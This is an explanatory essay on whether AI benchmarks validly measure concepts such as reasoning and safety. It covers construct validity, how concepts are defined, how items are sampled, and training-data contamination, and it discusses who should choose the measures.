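# Whether AI benchmarks measure what they claim, and who should choose the measures

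## What a benchmark score claims

An AI benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, and people use it to compare AI systems on some ability or trait. Modern benchmarking dates from the late 1980s. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) that researchers had promised DARPA, the American defense research agency that paid for much early AI work, machines that would translate languages or recognize objects within a few months or years, but had not delivered them. DARPA then turned to narrow tasks shared by all teams. Every team could build with the same public data, and each system was tested on data it had not seen.

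MNIST, a famous benchmark, consists of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, and the system has to identify the digit in each one. Current methods get about 99.87% of them right, and hardly anyone argues about what that number means. The meaning of a score for "reasoning", "safety" or "fairness" is more open to dispute, because nobody can collect a representative sample of any of these qualities and count a system's errors on it.

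### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, is simple enough to examine in detail. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It has about 8,500 problems written by people, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one problem, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the system has to work out that she sold 72 altogether.

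*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, divides each benchmark into a concept (which it calls a "phenomenon"), a task and a metric, and looks at these alongside the claim the benchmark's makers draw from the result. In GSM8K, the concept is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is exact match. If the correct answer is 72, any other number earns nothing, however good the working.

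People differ over what a score means. A cautious reader takes a score of 90% to mean that the system solves about nine in ten problems of this sort. Cobbe and colleagues, who made the benchmark, wanted more from it. They described the problems as "useful for probing the informal reasoning ability of large language models", and on OpenAI's website Cobbe and Kosaraju called grade-school math an "ideal testbed" for producing correct arguments and recognizing incorrect ones.

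Exact match scores only the final number, so a lucky answer counts the same as a correctly reasoned one. Cobbe and colleagues used the same rule to label solutions for training, and acknowledged that some solutions reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. A sound argument with one slip in the multiplication is also marked wrong, which is why they gave their models a calculator. Still, the score is related to working in steps. When they trained a smaller model to give the answer without writing out its working, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

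A model may also have been trained on the test problems or close copies of them. Other researchers therefore commissioned GSM1k, 1,000 new problems matched to the old ones for difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on it, according to *Excess Separability* (2026), while the leading families dropped little or nothing. GSM8K is also now too easy to separate the best systems. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, already lists harder math tests such as MATH-500 and AIME 2025 as "legacy".

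### What follows from the score alone

Some conclusions need very little theory. Write f for the model, xᵢ for a problem, yᵢ for its correct answer, and ℓ for a rule that gives 0 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong. The model's error on a test of n problems is the average

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

We want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over all the problems the test could have contained. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let us infer it from the measured error: the test problems must be independent of the model, so that it has not trained on them; they must be independent draws from a single population; and there must be enough of them. A thousand is a reasonable number. A model that gets 90% of them right has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000), or about one percentage point, so its true rate probably lies between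 88% and 92%.

GSM8K doesn't fully meet these conditions, because hired writers produced its problems instead of drawing them at random from a list of all grade-school problems. Even if it did, a score would support only a claim about more problems of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general point as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F, together with some assumptions A, imply the inference I. To get from "solves 90% of these" to "is good at mathematical reasoning", A has to include the assumption that grade-school word problems represent mathematical reasoning. To get to "reasons well", A has to include a good deal more, and the score is not evidence for any of these assumptions.

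### Why the score is a proxy

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the difficulty by comparing a person's height with their socioeconomic status. A ruler gives a slightly wrong height each time, but if the errors are not biased in one direction, the average of many readings approaches the true height. Socioeconomic status can't be measured directly, so researchers have to infer it from a proxy, which is something they can measure, such as income. Averaging a thousand pay slips gives a very exact figure for income but doesn't show how closely income matches status.

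Reasoning, like socioeconomic status, cannot be observed directly. Researchers can observe answers, written working, and how both change when someone rewords the question, but these are only signs of reasoning. Safety has the same problem, and people also disagree about which harms count. Any score for such a concept therefore measures a proxy, and a larger test makes the score steadier without improving the proxy. The proxy can also get worse with use, because measures tend to lose their value once people aim at them (Goodhart's law).

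Even measuring height involves decisions about what to measure. Somebody has to decide whether shoes count, and for a person who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may matter more than standing height. These decisions are easy to state and check, but similar decisions in a benchmark are often hidden in the choice of questions.

### From an idea to a number

In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier argued that their colleagues paid too little attention to whether their measurements reflected the intended concepts, and they proposed a four-level scheme for checking this. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social-science measurement, and adapts the scheme. Its running example is a measure of how much demeaning text about social groups a language model produces.

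| Level | What it is | In the example | Process that leads on from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings people attach to the idea | Anything anyone might mean by demeaning text, about any group | Systematization: narrowing the idea to an explicit definition with observable signs |
| Systematized concept | The explicit definition | Counts of listed language patterns, such as likening a group to animals, objects or a disease, for a few chosen groups | Operationalization: building the means of measuring those signs |
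| Measurement instrument | The items, guidelines, judges and scoring rules | Trained annotators, written guidelines, and a rule that adds up the counts | Application: using the instrument on a sample of the model's outputs |
| Measurements | The resulting numbers | A total for each output | Interrogation: checking the numbers, the instrument and the definition for validity |

The scheme separates disputes about a definition from disputes about the measurements, which usually get mixed up. Suppose disabled people object that the list of patterns omits a common one, calling disabled people "inspirational". They are disputing the definition, so training the annotators better would not answer their objection. If instead a software bug drops one of the counts from the total, the measurements are wrong however good the definition is. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems'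 Capabilities* (2024) describes validity problems in general as slippage between the levels, so a useful way to look for them is to check what was lost at each step in the table.

Wallach and colleagues find that math benchmarks such as GSM8K typically lack an explicit systematized concept, though their makers do some light systematizing, for instance when they decide whether to score correct answers or correct steps. The makers also start from different ideas. MATH's definition concerns "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath's concerns what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Two scores for "mathematical reasoning" may therefore measure quite different things, and a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell.

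### Kinds of evidence

Comparing an instrument's output with labels that people have supplied, as a machine-learning researcher might suggest, is not enough to validate a measure of an abstract concept, because the labels are also measurements that must be shown to be valid. Construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the concept it is said to measure, therefore has to rest on several kinds of evidence. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven, most of which are easiest to see with income as a proxy for socioeconomic status.

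A measure has *face validity* if it looks plausible at first sight. Ranking people by income has face validity because it puts a chief executive above a barista, as one would expect. Face validity is only weak evidence that a measure is valid, but a measure without it is unlikely to have much validity of other kinds.

*Content validity* is the degree to which a measure covers all of a concept and nothing else. Income is an incomplete measure of socioeconomic status because it leaves out wealth, education and occupation, so a rich artist who earns little scores too low. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) raises the same concern about benchmarks of "tool use", which may count only what a script can score, such as the share of a model's calls to other software that succeed.

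*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same concept. Income would partly agree with a fuller index that also includes wealth, education and family size, and the people they rate differently would show what income misses. The other measure must be sound, because two bad measures with the same fault can agree closely.

A measure has *discriminant validity* when it agrees less with measures of different concepts than with measures of the same concept. If a measure of socioeconomic status tracked gender perfectly, one would suspect it mostly measured gender. Wallach and colleagues cite a finding that math benchmark scores correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in a system's training data, which ought to have nothing to do with reasoning.

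*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts something outside the test. For example, taller people generally weigh more, so a good measure of height should predict weight to some extent. Predicting success on more problems from the same source does not count, because that is the generalization discussed on the previous pages.

*Hypothesis validity* is the degree to which the measurements support what researchers already believe about the concept. For example, people of lower socioeconomic status tend to have worse health, and so do people with low incomes, except in groups such as students from wealthy families, who have small incomes and good doctors. Income doesn't capture the family wealth that contributes to these students' status. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that the line between hypothesis validity and predictive validity is not always clear, and some traditions merge the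 two.

*Consequential validity* concerns the effects of using a measure and what they imply about whether to use it. A kitchen designer may measure a client's standing height perfectly and set the counter height by it, but if the client uses a wheelchair, the counter will be useless to them.

All of this assumes some reliability, meaning that the measure gives similar results when the thing measured has not changed. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness and 96 the following year. The teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

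### Valid for what use

The designer's tape measure worked properly, and the same reading would have been fine for ordering a coat. This is why Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of how a score is interpreted or used. A rival view treats it as a property of the instrument, so that a test is valid if the trait it is supposed to measure causes the differences in scores. This view has some merit, because if reasoning ability had no influence on GSM8K scores, no interpretation could make them measures of reasoning. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two views as complementary. However, someone who has to act on a score can work only on the question of how it is used.

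They borrow a four-step procedure from educational testing. An evaluator states the inference they want to draw, lists the conditions under which it would hold, collects evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. Bean and colleagues in effect do this for GSM8K. They conclude that it is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school math questions, and that contamination has probably contributed to the rise in scores over time. They ask for greater clarity when anyone extends the result to "logical reasoning".

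A benchmark that is valid in one context is therefore not automatically valid in another. Wallach and colleagues hold that anyone who uses an instrument in a new context must examine it again, and that the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes. The US standards agency NIST has moved in a similar direction. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft that would help organizations build evaluations for their own purposes instead of using one-size-fits-all tests.

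### What rests on the scores

The stakes have risen considerably since MNIST. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model can be classed as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law names benchmarks among the tools for evaluating them. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST expects sound evaluations to inform decisions about which AI systems to buy. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark intended to help government agencies determine the risk a model poses in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

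An agency that relies on such a score relies on somebody's definition of risk. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how much the definition matters with the example of hate speech, which can be defined as speech that promotes violence or as speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing in society. A model could do well on the first definition and badly on the second. Whoever picks the definition decides which of these results the score will reflect. This is one reason some researchers want the people affected by a system to help choose the definition, which is hard to do if they cannot see it.

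The most consequential definitions in the United States may be ones the public cannot see. An executive order of June 2026 created classified benchmarks for advanced models (Mullick, *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). On August 3 the White House said it had finalized its framework for evaluating such models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). In September, Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that large companies had read the framework, that open-source developers had mostly not seen it in advance, and that a coalition of groups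 from the left and the right wanted it published.

NIST, by contrast, posted its own draft guidance on benchmarks in January 2026 and invited comments from anyone, including people who only use evaluation reports. A coalition of civil rights and civil society organizations responded with a *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

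## Defining the ability before testing it

People can argue usefully about a definition only once someone has written it down in detail. Wallach and colleagues use the example of demeaning text to show how much detail this takes. Few would dispute their starting point, that a language model should not demean social groups.

### From a vague word to a count

They begin by choosing the groups: women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. This choice limits every later result, because a model could repeatedly insult immigrants and still score zero. They then define text as demeaning if it carries dehumanizing or offensive associations, or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. The definition doesn't specify what counts as an offensive association, so two careful readers could still disagree about most hard cases.

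For that, Wallach and colleagues turn to fields such as sociolinguistics and social psychology, where researchers have described patterns of demeaning language. A writer may equate a group with an animal, urge others to treat its members like animals, equate it with an object, give it the qualities of an object, or equate it with a disease. Each pattern yields an *indicator*, a variable whose value is the number of times the pattern occurs in one output. If c₁ to c_K are the counts for K patterns, the output's score is

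D = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K,

and the score for a set of outputs is the sum of their D values. A paragraph that twice likens older workers to worn-out machines and once calls them a cancer scores 3.

Adding up the counts is part of the definition, because it treats every instance as equally bad. A comparison to a chair counts as much as a comparison to a rat, and three careless similes count for more than one call to treat people as cattle. Anyone who disagrees could give the patterns different weights, or record only whether an output contains any of them. The total also grows with the number and length of the outputs, so a fair comparison of two models needs the same prompts and perhaps a correction for length.

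A definition this explicit lets people object to specific parts of it. A colleague might notice that the list contains no slurs. Somebody else might point out that when a disabled user wants help writing about their own experiences, the model's draft could be penalized with a high score for quoting the insults. Wallach and colleagues warn that a company that suppressed high-scoring text could censor outputs like this.

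Other benchmarks leave such decisions unsettled. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, give a general definition of a stereotype and then move almost directly to the test items. The crowdworkers who helped make them had to decide for themselves what counted as a stereotype, including whether a true generalization about a group did. A test of whether a model regurgitates its training data requires similar decisions, such as whether 30 copied tokens (short chunks of text) are enough or it takes 50, and whether a close translation is a copy. The answers could matter a good deal in a copyright dispute.

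Most benchmark makers define their concept in some way, but the definition is often contested. When there is no agreed definition, Bean and colleagues suggest at least stating what the concept excludes, for example that repeating memorized answers is not reasoning. This rules out one explanation of a high score but does not settle what reasoning is.

### Whether the concept causes its signs

Wallach and colleagues also ask that a definition specify whether the concept causes its observable signs or is defined by them. In their example, the patterns define demeaning text, so a paragraph that compares people to animals is demeaning because of that comparison. Anxiety seems to work the other way round, since it makes a person's palms sweat. Measurement specialists call the signs "reflective" when the concept causes them and "formative" when they define it.

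The Apgar score is a standard example of a composed concept. Virginia Apgar proposed it in 1952 as a quick way to judge a newborn's condition and whether the baby needs help to start breathing. As *The Apgar Score and Infant Mortality* explains, the examiner gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs (heart rate, breathing effort, muscle tone, reflexes and color), and a total of 7 or more suggests good to excellent condition. *Should indicators be correlated?* (Blotenberg, Schang and Boywitt, 2022) points out that the score is just as useful whether or not the five signs correlate. If a baby has a strong heartbeat and poor muscle tone, that doesn't mean either sign is a bad measure of health.

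They contrast this with tests of general intelligence, which psychologists usually think influences how well a person does on reasoning, knowledge and memory tasks alike. Scores on these tasks should therefore correlate, and a task whose scores don't correlate with the others is suspect.

The difference affects which items a test maker should keep. If one ability causes success on every item, an item that does not correlate with the rest is probably measuring something else, and the maker can drop it. In a test of a composed concept, dropping such an item may remove part of the concept. Blotenberg and colleagues describe a quality-of-life questionnaire for asthma patients whose developers compared two ways of choosing items. Choosing by statistical properties alone would have excluded several items that mattered a great deal to the patients.

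Whether two systems can be compared fairly on different items also depends on the kind of concept. Items that reflect a single ability are more or less interchangeable, as different thermometers are. Changing the items that make up a composed concept changes the concept itself, so the comparison is no longer fair. Until 2021, the American government's star ratings compared hospitals on different numbers and types of indicators, and hospitals that reported more indicators were less likely to get five stars. In Germany, researchers found that changing the set of indicators could move a hospital from the top half of a ranking to the bottom half.

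The choice also determines how far a result generalizes. Health researchers have long used a few "tracer" conditions to judge a hospital's care in general, which makes sense only if a single underlying quality drives the care of every condition. If overall quality is instead made up of separate parts, good asthma care is very little evidence of good care for a broken hip, and a hospital might concentrate on the tracers and neglect the rest. The same reasoning applies to inferring that a model has untested abilities because it succeeds on the tested ones.

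Finally, someone has to weight the parts. Avila (2015) finds that a plain sum suits concepts that cause their signs, while composed concepts are likely to need weights that preserve what each part contributes. But Larroulet Philippi (2026) explains in *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* that weights chosen to fit the data depend on what the total is meant to predict. Income, education and occupation may need one set of weights to predict life expectancy and another to predict happiness, though both totals would be called socioeconomic status. Some methodologists would abandon composed measures for this reason, but Larroulet Philippi would keep them as summaries tailored to one named outcome, and suggests that mathematical ability, usually treated as a cause of test scores, may be such a summary. A "reasoning" score that averages logic, math and planning has no such outcome unless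 its maker names one.

Testers cannot always tell from the data which kind of concept they have. Drug withdrawal plainly causes symptoms in newborns, but *Judging the Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome Assessment Tools to Guide Future Tool Development* reports that the symptoms vary so much between infants that the items correlate poorly, and it treats severity as composed. Brauer, Day and Graham (2026), in *What Kind of Thing Is Your Construct*, raise a third possibility, that the concept is a fiction. Their evidence from a measure of self-control in 30 countries ruled out a single trait behind the answers, but could not show whether the concept was composed or a fiction. Standard statistical checks can give good results in all three cases.

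According to Bean and colleagues, 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed define their concept as a composite. These concepts aren't necessarily formative, because a common ability could still underlie the parts, but the benchmarks' makers should at least explain how the parts fit together.

### Three accounts of validity

What else benchmark designers must do depends on what validity is. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of validity from the philosophy of psychology to determine which best suits tests of language models.

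The oldest comes from Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They held that saying scientifically what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs, and they called an interlocking system of such laws a *nomological network*. The laws may connect concepts to one another or to things people can observe, but at least some must involve observations. In an invented example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The ambition theory looks poor after further studies find that the test correlates with an established anxiety scale and with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The pattern of results fits what the theory of anxiety predicts, although no single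 result shows that the test measures anxiety.

Freiesleben applies this to a "reasoning" benchmark. Its maker would start with a network, and Freiesleben proposes the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used model of human cognitive abilities. In that theory, reasoning is a broad capability, with narrow tasks below it and a general factor, often called general intelligence, above it. The tasks include continuing sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, solving syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. The maker would build a separate benchmark for each task and check that its items represent the task and that its scores agree with other benchmarks of the same task. The reasoning score would then be defined as a weighted average of the task scores.

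The maker then uses the network to check the average against other capabilities. Reasoning scores should rise with scores for working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, and should be unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence. The maker tests these predictions on all the models on a leaderboard. If the correlations don't match the predictions, either a benchmark or the network needs to change. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because validation in machine learning is still immature.

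The psychologist Samuel Messick, whose account Michael Kane later refined, started from the inferences people draw from a score and the consequences of using it. Freiesleben and Zezulka's four-step procedure belongs largely to this tradition, and is roughly what a follower of Messick would require of a "reasoning" benchmark. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) lists suitable questions for someone who takes success at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a sign of reasoning. Do olympiad problems capture every component of reasoning, and nothing else? Would a model that excels at them also solve textbook linear algebra problems in a different format?

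Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid only if the trait it is meant to measure exists and causes the differences in scores. They want researchers to study how the trait produces the answers instead of how it correlates with other traits. Validating a "reasoning" benchmark this way would require finding whatever in the model amounts to reasoning and showing that it produces the correct answers.

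Freiesleben thinks this is too much to ask at present. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, have found mechanisms for fairly narrow things such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing as broad as reasoning. He finds that the use-based account is more modest but explains little about what the concept means, which is what people dispute with language models. A network gives the concept a meaning without requiring anyone to prove that reasoning exists inside the model. It is also easier to test on models than on people, because a researcher can run the same model on another fifty benchmarks, whereas people get tired.

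Borsboom and colleagues persuasively reply that correlations don't show what produced them. The models on a leaderboard differ in size, training data and the effort their developers put in, and a large, carefully trained model may beat a small one at nearly everything. Scores on reasoning and working memory benchmarks would then correlate even if neither benchmark measured what its name suggests. Freiesleben accepts that coherence falls short of a causal explanation, but argues that if a causal structure exists, it should produce systematic correlations. Missing correlations in a network are therefore stronger evidence against a benchmark than the expected correlations are for it. Defenders of the causal account could also accept that nobody can yet measure reasoning in models, and report only scores on tasks. Freiesleben calls this overly restrictive, since talk of capabilities helps people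 describe and predict what models do. But such talk helps only if the predictions come true, which needs to be checked.

A follower of Messick could answer that Freiesleben has already conceded much of the point by writing that the network account would benefit from the use-based tradition once attention turns to the legal and ethical implications of scores. Attention has already turned to them, now that benchmarks appear in the EU AI Act and in procurement decisions. Kane accepted that inferences about abstract concepts typically need a network. The two accounts fit together fairly well for a benchmark maker. The network defines what "reasoning" means, and a separate argument has to show that a high score justifies, say, letting the model review insurance claims.

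### Whether a finite test can show general ability

People use some benchmark scores to claim that a system is generally capable, which is a broader claim than that it can reason. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms of oddly sorted objects until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

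Raji and colleagues' main examples were ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks. Researchers treated progress on these as progress toward general vision and general language understanding. But the usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of them dog breeds, and GLUE's tasks were not derived from a theory of what understanding language involves. Raji and colleagues argued that any such dataset is a specific, limited selection, so it cannot represent an unlimited ability, even if more images or tasks are added. They did not object to benchmarks for well-specified tasks. For broader questions, they recommended other methods, such as audits and close analysis of a system's errors.

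A thousand problems can represent a much larger population, so a test's being finite is not enough to invalidate it. But general ability has no agreed population to draw from, since nobody can list all the tasks a person might want done and say how often each should appear. If general ability consists of success at all those tasks, Raji and colleagues are right, and results on a few dozen of them are little evidence about the rest. If instead one underlying ability causes success across tasks, a finite test could measure it, much as a thermometer under the tongue measures the temperature of the whole body. Anyone who claims this has to provide evidence of the common cause.

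Test suites have grown much broader since 2021, and testers such as Artificial Analysis combine results from many benchmarks into a single index. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) argues that general benchmarks cannot characterize broader capabilities even in aggregate. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) goes further and calls benchmarks worthless for inferring general intelligence from correct answers, since a system may have reached the answers some other way. That claim is too strong, because although one correct answer has many possible explanations, success on hundreds of different tasks rules out many of them and is unlikely to come from a trick that works on only one format. Such success is evidence of wide competence on the kinds of task in the suite.

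Benchmarks systematically leave out some kinds of tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) observes that a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on. Benchmark suites therefore tend to favor the tasks on which models improve fastest, and leave out work with vague instructions and messy environments. They can also underestimate a model's ability, since it may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) or because unrelated software breaks.

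The same work recommends adding "open-world" evaluations, in which a system attempts a long, realistic task and people may step in to clear such obstacles. Evaluators can't repeat these evaluations hundreds of times, so the results are better at showing that a system can do something than at showing how often it will. These evaluations test systems in the real world, but each covers only a small part of it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead describes tasks by the abilities they require, so that results can inform predictions about new tasks. This replaces the single claim of generality with several narrower ones that evaluators can test.

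Raji and colleagues' argument is therefore still a valid objection to treating an index as a measure of general ability, no matter how capable models have become. It is a weaker objection to using a broad suite to compare models on the kinds of work the suite includes.

### Whether "reasoning" means the same for a model

When people hear that a colleague reasons well, they also expect the colleague to remember the start of a long argument and to do simple sums correctly. These expectations are reasonable for people because the abilities tend to go together, in a pattern described by the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Freiesleben notes that readers naturally apply the same expectations to a model, although some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory.

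AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A student who can solve them can presumably also multiply larger numbers, given some patience. Bean and colleagues warned in 2025 that success on such problems would not predict how language models performed with larger numbers, on which they struggled. Even an accurate score therefore did not support the same inference about models as about students.

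A model's score on a human test does not automatically mean what a person's score would. Wallach and colleagues caution against simply transferring tests made for people to models, and Freiesleben notes that many of the conditions for a test's validity depend partly on who takes it. For example, a language model may have read thousands of old intelligence-test questions before taking such a test, which few people have done.

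He would still begin with the human network, because it keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to the ordinary one, and would revise it where models turn out to differ. But the revised meaning may reach only specialists, while everyone else keeps the old one. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar case, in which one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others and another also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence then convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. A benchmark maker may likewise use "reasoning" to mean a weighted average of scores on sequences, syllogisms and plans, while a hospital manager reading the result takes it to mean the good sense expected of a colleague. If the manager needs a model that can keep track of a patient's history through a long conversation, someone has to test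 that directly.

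## Choosing the tasks and the scoring rule

Suppose the hospital manager asks a team to build that test. The team has to find conversations in which a patient's history matters, choose which ones to include, decide on the format of the answers and how to mark them, and work out whether a gap between two models' scores is more than luck. Even with a good definition, a poor choice at any of these steps can stop the test from measuring what it was meant to measure.

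### What benchmark makers usually do

The review by Bean and colleagues is the broadest evidence on how researchers choose tasks and scoring rules. It began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, the latest from 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a small language model left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers examined the 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

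Of these papers, 78.2% define the concept they measure. Reviewers judged about half of those definitions contested. The reported figure is 47.8%, but the recommendations give it as a share of all benchmarks, not just those with definitions, and the appendix counts 225 contested concepts and 203 widely agreed ones, which would make it nearer 53%.

The reviewers found that 53.4% of the papers offer evidence that their benchmark is valid, but they counted fairly weak evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design captured what users want. The review also reports that 31.2% compare their results with a more realistic setting, but its appendix lists only 23 papers that did so. The reviewers seem to have counted the other 119 because they thought those benchmarks were already realistic.

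Two reviewers separately coded 46 of the papers to check consistency. Their mean agreement was 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.073 on whether a paper defines its concept, because the reviewers agreed on 54% of papers and would have agreed on 50% by chance. Agreement was also low on how authors sampled their items (0.122) and how realistic the tasks were (0.146), and somewhat better on whether they gave evidence of validity (0.305). The percentages for these questions are therefore rough. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything since 2024.

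Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the concept, measure only that concept, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for leaks, compare models statistically, study the errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. They don't expect every benchmark to meet all of them, and suggest that authors publish the checklist with a reason for each recommendation they skip.

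### Where the items come from

Authors wrote at least some items by hand in 43.3% of the benchmarks. They took items from older benchmarks in 42.6%, used exams and other existing material in 38.2%, and had language models generate items in 31.2%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 38.2% for older benchmarks and exams together, which is impossible if 42.6% reuse benchmarks alone, and 47.5% for generated items.)

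Writing new items gives the team the most control, and no model has seen them, but it is expensive. CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts labeled by law students and attorneys, cost an estimated $2 million. Reusing items from older benchmarks is cheap and allows comparison with earlier results, but their faults carry over to the new benchmark. Exams come with human scores for comparison, but they were designed for people. Generated items are cheap and plentiful, but somebody has to check them, and they may cover only the kinds of cases the generating model tends to produce.

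The team could also take its tasks from real work, in this case records of actual consultations. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a person's request. At least 40.7% used some constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. A strong argument for real work is that it makes the test more like the system's actual use.

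But people don't do their jobs in order to produce test items. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from public software projects. The model gets a report of a problem and has to change the code so that it passes tests the project's programmers wrote. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers wrote these reports and tests for one another, often during long discussions. The report may therefore omit something the tests require.

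### Items that leak into training data

Anything public may end up in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen to a benchmark. Developers may scrape its files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They may also train on similar practice questions, or deliberately include test items. Filtering out exact copies does not remove paraphrased questions.

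*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) has unusually direct evidence. Its researchers studied base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. A base model naturally continues with more questions in the same style, but some of these models wrote out other real test questions with the official answers, none of which were in the input.

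Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and in one case copied the original's misspelling of "example". It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

The researchers then rescored four models on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place to last. This shows that its lead depended on items it had seen. But 68.6 is not an estimate of ERNIE's ability, because it could probably have solved some of those items anyway. The method can also err in a model's favor, since it catches only near-exact copies and will miss a model that learned from paraphrases.

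The evidence for finished models is less direct. Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, includes a task to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but when the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. The model may have guessed them, since choral ranges are fairly standard. But an automatic judge found it stating hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks during ordinary work, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

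A team can protect its test by keeping some items private and putting a canary string (a unique piece of text that helps developers find and filter out the file) in the public ones. It can also change familiar items slightly and check whether scores drop. On 89 coding tasks, such changes cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new versions were harder, so it helps to have people try both versions.

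The team can instead generate new items for every test. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes a company's benchmark built from 19 question templates. Software fills in random values and creates new files each time. A model can't memorize the answers, but it could still learn the templates.

### Which items to include

A benchmark contains only a sample of the items it could have contained. About 39% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, meaning they drew on whatever data was easy to get; 12.3% relied on it entirely and 27.0% in part.

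AIME problems are designed to be solved without a calculator, so their arithmetic is easy. A benchmark that reuses them also leaves out hard arithmetic, even though nobody decided to exclude it. A team can detect a gap like this by rewriting some problems with larger numbers and checking whether the scores change.

Random sampling avoids such accidents and justifies the usual error bars, but it requires a list to draw from. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used it at all. A random sample can also miss rare cases that matter. If one patient in 500 mentions a dangerous allergy early in a conversation, a random sample of 200 conversations may well include no such case.

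More than half the benchmarks (55.2%) used some targeted sampling, in which authors list the kinds of task they want to cover and pick items for each. This would ensure that the allergies are included. But the overall score then depends on how many items of each kind the authors chose, so a model could gain several points just because they included more routine cases. It is usually best to divide the possible items into kinds, sample randomly within each, and report a score for each kind as well as a total weighted by how often the kinds occur in practice.

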